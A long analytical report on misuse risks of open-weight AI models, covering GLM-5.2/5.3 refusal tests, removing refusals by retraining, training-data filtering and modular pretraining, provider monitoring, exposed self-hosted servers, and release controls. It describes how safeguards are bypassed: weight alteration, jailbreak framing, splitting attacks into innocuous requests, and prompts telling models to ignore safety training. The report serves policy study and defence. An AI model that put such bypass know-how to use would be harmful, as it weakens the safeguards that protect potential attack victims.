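eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) lists the work that passes from a hosting provider to an organisation that runs the model itself: access control, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and enforcing its own usage policy.

Access control matters more for GLM-5.2 than for an ordinary office tool because the model will help write exploits. If every employee can reach the server, any of them can get that help, and so can an intruder who gets onto the internal network. The investigators' requests also contain the stolen credentials, so the team has to guard the model's records as carefully as the original log.

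Those records are still necessary because investigators may need to show later which conclusions came from a model and what input it was given. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to the police, and both will want to trace findings back to the evidence. A self-hosted model leaves no history of who asked what unless the operator saves it.

Attack material can also contain text written to steer a language model. An analysis agent that reads it should therefore have no live passwords and no way to change the systems under investigation.

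Checking the model's origin is difficult. Z.ai trained GLM-5.2, NVIDIA compressed it, and both published their versions on the site of Hugging Face, the company under attack. The operator can compare the downloaded files with the published ones, but that only helps if the site has not been tampered with. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. Even with an untampered copy, the operator can learn little about how the model was trained, and NVIDIA lists the training data as undisclosed. One of NVIDIA's recommended start-up commands also lets code packaged with the model run on the server, so the operator should read that code first.

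The operator must also judge accuracy. NVIDIA warns that the model may give wrong answers or leave out key information, and asks users to test it on their own kind of work. Outside tests give a rough idea of the error rate. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 investigation challenges set by the security company Graphistry, eWeek reported. Claude Opus, working inside Graphistry's own investigation software, solved 35. The company Semgrep found a similar advantage for purpose-built software in tests of finding a common type of access flaw in web programs. A team therefore also needs software around the model, which does not come with the weights.

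Some of the model's mistakes are easy to spot, such as a wrongly decoded message, which usually comes out as gibberish. But if the model labels a real theft as a decoy, the output looks as convincing as a correct one, and the company may fail to warn a customer. Hugging Face could check such judgements against both its own platform's logs and the agent's log, which the team recovered while stopping the attack. Many victims have only their own platform's logs.

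### Other defensive uses in 2026

No other defensive use of a local model from 2026 is as well documented. The editor's letter in *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, an issue of The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions that the writer's team recently had its "own version" of Hugging Face's experience with closed models. The letter is better evidence of refusals by closed models than of the value of using a local one instead.

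A developer claimed that Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused the work. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, repeated the claim as evidence against limits on American models. SiliconANGLE (2026) cautioned that the claim rests on the developer's word and that the cost means little without knowing the exact work. Repairing bugs also has different requirements from investigating a break-in. The code may be public, in which case a third-party host would work as well as a private server, and a programmer can test each repair before using it.

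## Which safeguards remain once weights are public

Hugging Face's investigators got past Anthropic's filters by moving their work to a model on their own servers. Anyone with the hardware can do the same for any purpose. The only safeguards left are those that come with the weights and any that the person running the model adds.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* considers model-level and system-level safeguards, as well as procedures such as identity checks. These safeguards differ greatly in how well they work on a downloaded copy of a model.

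| Safeguard | What happens to it on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Request filters, monitoring, account bans | Absent unless the operator adds them |
| Filter published alongside the weights | Works until the operator switches it off |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Present, but anyone can alter the weights to weaken them |
| Knowledge left out of the training text | Still missing, though retraining or documents in the prompt can supply some of it |
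| Deletion from a sharing site | No effect on copies people already have |

Published filters are still worth releasing, in the institute's view, because they can prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated misusers.

### Refusals trained into the weights

Developers usually add refusal training late, after a model has learned most of what it knows from a huge body of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that late training rarely changes the underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and further training can quickly restore a hidden ability.

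People who hold the weights can therefore weaken a model's refusals while keeping most of its abilities. Developers have tried to make refusals resist tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to defeat current methods. Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining undoes any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome.

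CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tests one open model's refusals before anyone tampers with them. CAISI ran the weights on its own cloud servers without extra filters, as a self-hosting user might. It sent the model 30 single requests for help with offensive work, such as developing payloads or evading defences, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI repeated the requests using the most effective of 30 publicly known methods for getting around refusals. That method often made the model's answers less detailed.

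By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten longer tasks, in which a model works for up to 300 messages to turn a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into an exploit. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request lacks an openly malicious framing, which an attacker can easily leave out.

CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts and did not alter the weights. In September, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested GLM-5.2's successor with altered weights. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that refusals fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests. The altered model's general scientific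 ability remained broadly similar.

The rate on the remaining set fell to 12%, according to the Japanese ITmedia report *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, which puts the computing cost of the change at about $4,400. Most misusers don't need to spend that money, because one person can alter a model and share the result. Kumari notes that several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

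CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, warns that removing refusals from the largest models is uncertain and can measurably degrade them. The damage to GLM-5.3 seems to have been small, since ITmedia reports that some of its cyber scores fell by only a few percent.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to closed models and was considering a stock-market listing, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* pointed out. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered this charge in a July company statement, denying that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and calling for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The conflict of interest matters less for the refusal figures, which other researchers can check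 by downloading GLM-5.3, than for the study's comparison with Claude.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never got past Claude's. However, Claude had Anthropic's safeguards in place, and outsiders could not alter its weights because they didn't have them. OpenAI removed most of the refusals from its own model by retraining it, so anyone with a closed model's weights could probably remove its refusals just as easily. The study also describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards". According to Tom's Hardware, the unmodified model refused about as often as Anthropic's models did, so it did have safeguards at release, although they were easy to get around.

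### What model-sharing sites can do

Most people get weights from a sharing site, usually Hugging Face, so the site can decide which altered models are easy to find. Hugging Face's policy covers content designed to disrupt or break into computer systems. Clear violations are subject to immediate action, according to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Users can also report a model, which opens a public discussion on its page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

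Hugging Face's enforcement has been patchy. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation published in November by the newsletter Transformer, reported that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while plenty of others remained. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gave a narrower count of about 600 for 2024. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the site had also removed some tools for making fake sexual images after press investigations but left many others up.

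Models that lack refusals can be found even when their uploaders don't label them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) maps how models on the hosting site descend from one another and which datasets their makers used. Starting from a few models known to lack refusals, its software estimates which of their relatives also lack them, and it identified more than 11,000.

Deciding which of them to delete is harder. Many people alter models for authorised tests of their own systems, and Tom's Hardware describes simulated attacks as the main reason for making them. A security team whose local model keeps refusing to explain malware has a good reason to want an altered one. Deleting every model without refusals would hurt those users along with criminals, but a model advertised for attacks is a much clearer case for deletion. Judging models by how they are advertised is close to GitHub's approach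 to malware, which is based on conduct. A site that follows this approach will leave up many models that would help an attacker as much as the ones it deletes.

Clubic's *Hugging Face* reports that platforms might also restrict publishing to verified members or vet developers before giving them certain functions, mainly to protect the platforms' own servers after a run of break-ins. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, fears such limits would close off open-source AI just as it has gained public support. She says the site has to be permissive towards contributors. Checks on publishers would reveal little about downloaders, since most of the site's models can be downloaded without an account.

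### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If refusals are easy to remove and the model still has the knowledge, a developer could try to keep that knowledge out from the start. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text. *Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tests the effect of removing some of that text.

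O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter, using biology related to biological weapons as their test case. In the first stage, a program searches each document for words on a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 sensitive documents. Documents with fewer than two listed words, more than 90% of the total, are kept without further review. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the rest and decides which to remove. This distinguishes a text about engineering viruses from a news story that mentions a pathogen twice. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

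They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents, without using the classifier. For a third, they used the classifier only during the last part of training. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions that stand in for the dangerous material without containing it. The unfiltered model got about half right, compared with the quarter expected from guessing.

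The filtered models had far less of this knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. To test whether a misuser could restore the knowledge, the team retrained the models on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of that text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

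The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful material helped, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. The models were also small and deliberately modest, and the tests of filtering covered only biology.

Filtering training data has not always worked. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss proved ineffective, though they say comparisons are difficult because developers seldom publish how much text they removed. From the studies so far, they conclude that removing the text of a whole scientific or engineering field gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic or trying to filter out a tendency such as toxicity. They leave open whether filtering can limit skills like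 hacking, which are closely tied to useful ones.

### Training a part that can be removed

Filtering a model's training data withholds the removed knowledge from everyone, even defenders who need it. The developer could train a second model for them on the full text, but that would double the training cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both versions from one training run. The work comes from the research company AE Studio, with co-authors and computing support from Anthropic.

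A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, the method adds a small module for each sensitive field beside a large core. The layer's output is a sum:

output = core(x) + m₁ · virology(x) + m₂ · cybersecurity(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training on cybersecurity text always updates the cybersecurity module but updates the core only some of the time, half in the main experiment, so much of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. Training on ordinary text always updates the core, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the core works well with or without one. Switching a module off after training removes most of the knowledge it holds.

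Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored each model by how much ordinary training it would take to predict a field's text equally well, so a score of 0.6 matches a normal model after 60% of its training on all the data. One modular model nearly matched five separately filtered models, using a fifth of their combined training compute.

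The modules did better than filtering when only some texts were labelled by field, as would be the case with real data. With half the text labelled, the filtered models still reached 0.85 on fields they were meant to lack, because unlabelled documents from those fields remained in their training data, while the modular model reached 0.60. Unlabelled cybersecurity texts apparently still trained mainly the module that had already specialised in them.

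Casper and colleagues had asked whether larger models would need more thorough filtering. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between filtered and full models on the removed fields grew with size, which is encouraging. But GLM-5.3 has about 150 times as many weights as the largest of these models. The retraining test was also mild, using about half a million tokens, one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a determined adversary to recover part of what the developer removed. They don't know how well the separation holds up when a developer later trains the model to follow instructions.

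For open-weight releases, Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the sensitive modules before publishing. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. Amodei's July statement mentions this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. However, defenders would no longer be able to use the removed skills from that model on a private server. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it provided such skills on a private server.

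### Why hacking skill is harder to remove

*Deep Ignorance* showed at small scale that developers can remove specialist texts on dangerous pathogens from the training data and still have a capable general model. Software is different because a flaw is usually a mistake in ordinary code. Finding it requires reading the code closely and working out what happens when the input is strange, and programmers need the same skill to prevent or repair the mistake. Removing all the text that teaches this skill would mean removing much of the code that makes these models valuable. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when skills overlap this much.

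Their own experiment shows the difficulty, because its cybersecurity text consisted of academic papers and ordinary programming code stayed in the core. Without its module, the model scored worse at predicting security papers, but this doesn't show that it is worse at finding flaws in programs, a skill it may have partly learned from the code.

The training of GLM-5.3 illustrates the overlap between defensive and offensive skills on a much larger scale. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and its ability to build exploits improved more than the company intended, with an ExploitBench score more than double its predecessor's. If training a model to find flaws also teaches it to exploit them, a developer can't easily release the defensive skill without the offensive one.

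Z.ai said that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*. Post-training is the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Filtering pretraining data happens before that stage, so it could at most have given the model a weaker start. Biological knowledge that exists mainly in documents is easier to withhold than a skill that a model can learn by practising on software.

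Exploit development also often starts from information an attacker can give the model. In the tasks CAISI used, the model gets the vulnerable program and the patch that fixes it, and attackers can often find both for open-source software. Filtering protected the biology models least when someone supplied the missing information, so a similar filter would probably protect less against exploit development. A model developer could instead leave security tasks out of post-training for the version it publishes. That would make the open model less useful to defenders, and anyone with enough computing power could train it on those tasks later.

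## Misuse that no provider can see

A company that hosts a model also has a record of its users' requests. Reviewing that record across all accounts, known as centralised monitoring, lets the company spot suspicious patterns spread over many requests, ban the accounts behind them, warn victims and authorities, and learn which safeguards fail. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's team also tries to work out who is behind the activity.

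### What providers have caught

A misuser can split an attack into requests that each look like ordinary programming or authorised testing, and a filter that judges them one at a time may let them all through. A provider can also examine the requests together. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations. The group used Claude for several tasks at once, including searching for flaws in security products, writing malware and studying foreign governments' networks. Someone who saw only the search for flaws could have taken it for legitimate research, especially as two of the members were university students. Anthropic could see that the tasks shared tools and infrastructure, and it banned the accounts.

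Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only bans with enough detail to analyse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that 67.3% of these users had used AI to write malware. OpenAI counts networks of accounts instead. It reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that by October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 since February 2024, including networks used for scams and political influence campaigns as well as hacking.

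Warnings matter most when the victim doesn't yet know about the break-in. Anthropic traced several break-ins to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. One affiliate breached a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another break-in, the thieves reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic banned accounts linked to the affiliates and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims. Providers also depend on warnings from others. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a tip from WhatsApp and later shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

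A provider can also use past misuse to repair its defences. Anthropic used the 832 cases to update the classifiers that look for its highest-risk users, and extended its other detectors to behaviour that the analysis had linked to high risk. It did the same after discovering that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News attributed that discovery partly to Anthropic running its models on a closed system.

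Outsiders cannot inspect the records behind any of these reports. Anthropic also chose its September cases because they were notable and new, so they are weak evidence of how common misuse is.

### What a downloaded copy hides

When a criminal runs a model on a private machine, no provider compares the requests, there is no account to ban, and the developer doesn't find out how the model's refusals failed. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin said an attacker could run GLM-5.2 locally "with zero visibility to any provider or defender".

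Even when no provider can see the misuse, the target of an attack can still see the traffic on its own network and capture the malware, whichever model helped to write it. It usually can't see the model's part in the attack. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) gives an example involving a commercial tool. The company's analysts first thought VoidLink, elaborate Linux malware, was months of work by a team. The finished malware did not reveal how it was made, but planning files that the developer accidentally exposed showed that one person had produced more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week with a commercial AI programming tool.

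A company that hosts an open model can still monitor its users. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attacker who used DeepSeek's model through the company's own service. DeepSeek could therefore see his requests, though Unit 42 does not report any action by the company.

Unit 42 learned about the attacker because his AI agent started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed his tools, target lists and session logs to the internet. He had tried to break into more than 460 targets. The attempts that the agent ran by itself failed, but working by hand he took data from three organisations and gained control of 11 other systems.

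OpenAI's safeguards refused some of his requests. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had also disabled an account that it believes was his. He had switched off local storage of his sessions with OpenAI's coding tool, so Unit 42 found none of them on his server, but that setting did not affect OpenAI's own records. If he had run the model locally, no provider would have had a record of the sessions.

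Technical methods for tracing models do not make up for this lack of monitoring. Developers can put a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, into a model, but Casper and colleagues report that compression or further training can make current watermarks undetectable. Mapping how all the models on a sharing site descend from one another would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and even a complete map would not show what people did with the models. Casper and colleagues also found no mention of any tracing method in the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families from 2025.

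### Studying exposed servers

Outsiders can observe some self-hosted models because their owners have left them open to the internet. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys published the largest survey of such models that this report covers. They looked for servers running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone.

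SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 different servers in 130 countries, recorded over 293 days. Many appeared only briefly, and the 13% that appeared more than 100 times accounted for almost 76% of all observations. Nearly half of the servers advertised that their models could use tools, such as running code or connecting to other software, so a stranger who reached one might be able to do more than generate text.

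The researchers looked for signs of misuse in system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. They could read these prompts for roughly a quarter of the models they observed and judged that 7.5% of the readable ones could enable harm, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. That is about 2% of all the models observed. The potential harms included hacking, fraud, harassment and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. Separately, SentinelOne found at least 201 servers with standard prompts instructing the model to ignore its safety training.

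Neither figure measures actual misuse. The researchers could see the operators' instructions but not what people then asked the models to do. An operator may have written a permissive prompt for authorised testing or out of curiosity, while a criminal can do harm with a server whose prompt looks harmless. A model already trained not to refuse doesn't need a special prompt, so the method can miss the models most useful to an attacker.

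The sample also leaves out anyone who uses another program or keeps the server private. A careful criminal has good reason to keep it private, which takes no effort with Ollama, so the survey is better at finding careless operators than dangerous ones. Most of the models were also modest, with 8 to 14 billion weights the most common size, and the observations ended before Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

Even when researchers can find a server, they often can't find anyone responsible for it. SentinelOne could not classify the network type of up to 19% of the servers, and many others were on home connections, where no cloud company can switch them off. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who directs SentinelOne's security research, compared the situation to an "iceberg" and called some of the use "obviously criminal". Reuters asked Meta, whose Llama models were the most common in the survey, how people could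 report abuse of open models. A spokesperson did not answer the question but pointed to the company's protection tools and guide to responsible use.

### Why few reports prove little

Most detailed reports of AI misuse come from companies that can monitor their users. The number of reports about a type of model depends on how much people misuse it and how likely anyone is to notice and publish each case. If people rarely notice misuse, a lack of reports is only weak evidence that it is uncommon.

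Suppose investigators detect and publicly report one in five criminal campaigns that use hosted models, but only one in a hundred that use self-hosted ones. These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. The table gives the chance that no campaign is reported, for different numbers of campaigns.

| | Chance of no reports if there are 5 campaigns | Chance of no reports if there are 50 campaigns |
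|---|---|---|
| Hosted models (1 in 5 noticed) | 33% | About 1 in 70,000 |
| Self-hosted models (1 in 100 noticed) | 95% | 61% |

If investigators published no reports of campaigns using hosted models, that would all but rule out 50 such campaigns. A lack of reports on self-hosted models should hardly change anyone's estimate, because it is likely whether or not 50 campaigns took place. The same reporting rates also distort comparisons. If there were 50 campaigns of each kind, investigators would publish, on average, about ten reports on hosted models and half a report on self-hosted ones, a ratio of 20 to 1 despite equal misuse.

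OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case in which a provider learned of reported local model use by accident. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. Other reports from this user described using locally run AI models, and one mentioned testing the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm that claim, and would never have seen it if the user had also edited the reports on a local model. This was an influence campaign, but providers are just as limited in detecting the use of local models for hacking.

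Early in 2026, Check Point Research read criminal forums and found growing interest in self-hosting models, mainly to avoid filters, bans and scrutiny. But local models often disappointed the people who tried them, and one seller of attack tools called running them "more of a burden than something productive". This is direct evidence that commercial models were still the practical choice for these people, so part of the gap in reports probably reflected a real difference in use. The forums are also a skewed sample because, as Check Point Research acknowledged, the more capable attackers leave "far fewer traces" there.

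This evidence was also soon out of date. In June, after GLM-5.2 came out, Axios reported that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals. Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, concluded that ready-made AI tools for crime were widely available for local use in the first half of 2026, and called the result a "major visibility gap for defenders". Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint was more cautious, telling Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malware found in real attacks weren't very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

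In August, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This alone doesn't establish that the model was open or ran on the attackers' own hardware, because an agent is separate software that directs a model. In Unit 42's case, the attacker ran an open-source agent on his own server, while the model ran on DeepSeek's.

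### What monitoring misses and whom it exposes

Providers see more of the misuse of models they host, but their view is still far from complete. Anthropic's September report includes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, the codes that customers' programs use to reach Claude. Requests made with a stolen key look as if they come from its owner. A ShinyHunters affiliate used another stolen key for about three weeks. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The researchers who documented that case worked from a copy of his files found on a compromised machine he was using for attacks, much as Unit 42 did with its attacker.

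Bans work only on the service that issues them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions the return of a probable Russian influence operation and a growing number of misusers who combine several companies' models, so that each provider sees only part of the work. Bans still make misuse harder. On the forums that Check Point Research read, people trying to get around Claude's filters learned that workarounds were expensive to develop because Anthropic eventually closed the accounts. But a criminal who tires of losing accounts may switch to a less strict service or a local model. Unit 42 thinks its attacker probably chose DeepSeek partly for this reason. Strict monitoring by some providers could therefore push some misuse to places where nobody sees it, making those providers' records a poorer guide to the total.

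Monitoring also exposes legitimate users' secrets. Check Point Research found that about one in 31 prompts sent to AI services from company networks in early 2026 carried a high risk of leaking sensitive data, such as source code or confidential business information. The proportion is probably much higher for incident responders like Hugging Face's, who valued keeping their logs in-house.

A private server protects that evidence only if outsiders can't reach it. Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that hackers have built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency at the owners' expense. A responder who neglects access control may therefore expose a victim's passwords to strangers instead of to a provider.

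## Models that cannot be updated or withdrawn

A centralised update is a change that a host makes once on its own servers and that takes effect for every user. Anthropic, for example, used what it learned from accounts it had banned to change the classifiers that every later request passes through. A host can repair a safeguard, replace a model or end access to it without needing users' agreement.

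The developer of an open-weight model can fix a fault in a new version but cannot recall the old one, even by deleting it from a sharing site.

### Why a new version doesn't replace the old one

Ordinary software also runs on machines its maker doesn't control, but makers still fix most of it. When a browser has a security flaw, the maker publishes a repaired version. Because the flaw puts their own passwords at risk, people install it, though often slowly.

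A weak safeguard in a language model mostly endangers people other than its user. If someone finds a way of wording requests that gets an open-weight model to write ransomware, the developer can release a version that refuses. It makes little difference whether a hospital that uses the model to summarise letters installs the new version, because the hospital was never going to ask for ransomware. Someone who wants ransomware has every reason to keep the old copy. If the new version is more capable, they may download it and remove its refusals.

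Hosts can respond to the same discovery within hours or days. In June 2026 Anthropic set up a team to watch for reported bypasses around the clock, and promised to start deploying temporary defences against the most severe kind as soon as it confirmed their severity. It is also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. An open-weight developer could use the same scale, but it could not change the copies people already have, however severe the bypass.

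A provider can change a hosted model quickly, but its users have no say in the changes. When Anthropic tightened Claude Fable 5's filters that summer, nobody could keep using the earlier ones.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The bypass behind that change had already led to a much blunter use of central control. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

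| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | US government approves its return to a set of American organisations |
| June 30 | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| July 1 | Available again worldwide | Access restored, with talks continuing on wider access for partners |

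According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's export control order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its other models stayed available.

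The export controls lasted 18 days. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounds this to two weeks, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) to about three. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. An Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

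The shutdown probably prevented little harm. The order followed the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported, and by Anthropic's account the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Anyone looking for those flaws between June 12 and July 1 could have used a copy of Kimi, which an order to Anthropic did not affect. Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its product back, and the government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter to the company. Still, the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had added a classifier and made some promises, so the danger seems to have been manageable without a shutdown.

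The suspension affected users who were under no suspicion. The partners using Mythos 5 for defence lost access for at least two weeks, and foreign partners were still waiting when the controls ended. The National Law Review warned that a company could lose service even if its own staff raised no export problem. It advised companies to look for internal tools that called the suspended models, since some might have switched to the newest model automatically, and to consider rerouting or disabling those tools.

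Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Reuters saw that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included reporting malicious activity to the government. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI, Sobhan reported.

In July, 235 companies, including NVIDIA, Amazon and the organiser, Microsoft, signed an open letter defending open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes its warning that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", and thinks the worry about government limits was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5. The point about dependence holds even though several signatories would profit from more self-hosting, most directly NVIDIA, which sells the hardware.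 A response team halfway through an investigation on Fable 5 would have had to stop or switch models on June 12, while a team with a downloaded model could have continued. Switching could have been fairly easy, since Opus 4.8 was still available, but a team that needed the stronger model would have been worse off.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, but objected to how it had used that power. It argued that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for "recalling a commercial model", and that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. A recall order, whether mistaken or justified, would not work on an open-weight model. It could stop the developer from publishing its next version, and perhaps make an American site delete the current one, but copies on private disks would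 remain usable.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Developers worried about a new model can stage its release, widening access in steps and checking for problems at each one. A developer that hosts the model can reverse any step. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request that June, and could have restricted it to them again if problems had appeared after the public launch. With open weights, the developer can pause or reverse the release only until it publishes the weights.

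Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but withheld the weights for two weeks of testing with selected partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent verified-access schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Z.ai withheld only the weights of GLM-5.3 from the public. Paying customers could use the model through Z.ai's coding products and API, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. On August 17 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the launch page and warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

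On August 28 Z.ai published the weights on Hugging Face under a licence with one unusual condition. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company that sells access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if its group has taken more than $10 billion in revenue over any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition gives Z.ai some say over the biggest cloud companies, which are the hosts most likely to have monitoring teams anyway, but none over smaller hosts or people running the model at home.

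Copies of the model spread quickly. By September 2 the main version had 94,403 downloads, and compressed versions made by Unsloth had another 74,544. Three other groups had each made a copy in NVIDIA's 4-bit format. The model's page on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, showed 442,064 downloads by September 8 and let anyone download the files without approval. These figures don't measure the number of users, since one company may download a model many times. Kumari reported that developers also published versions with weakened refusals within days of the launch.

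The page also shows that Z.ai last changed something there on September 4. The change did not affect copies downloaded in August, which will stay the same unless their owners download the files again.

### What a delay can buy

A delay gives the developer a last chance to strengthen the safeguards before copies exist. KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, wrote in its article *GLM-5.3* that outsiders could not judge what Z.ai had achieved in the two-week delay. In later simulated attacks run by the security firm Irregular, the model refused none of the offensive tasks, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic's study found that the model does refuse most openly harmful requests. Z.ai may have improved this during the delay, but nobody outside the company has compared the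 model from before and after.

The developer also learns something about how customers behave during the delay. In those two weeks, customers used the model behind Z.ai's filters. Their requests could show where the filters failed, but not what people would do with the weights after removing the refusals, which wasn't possible until August 28.

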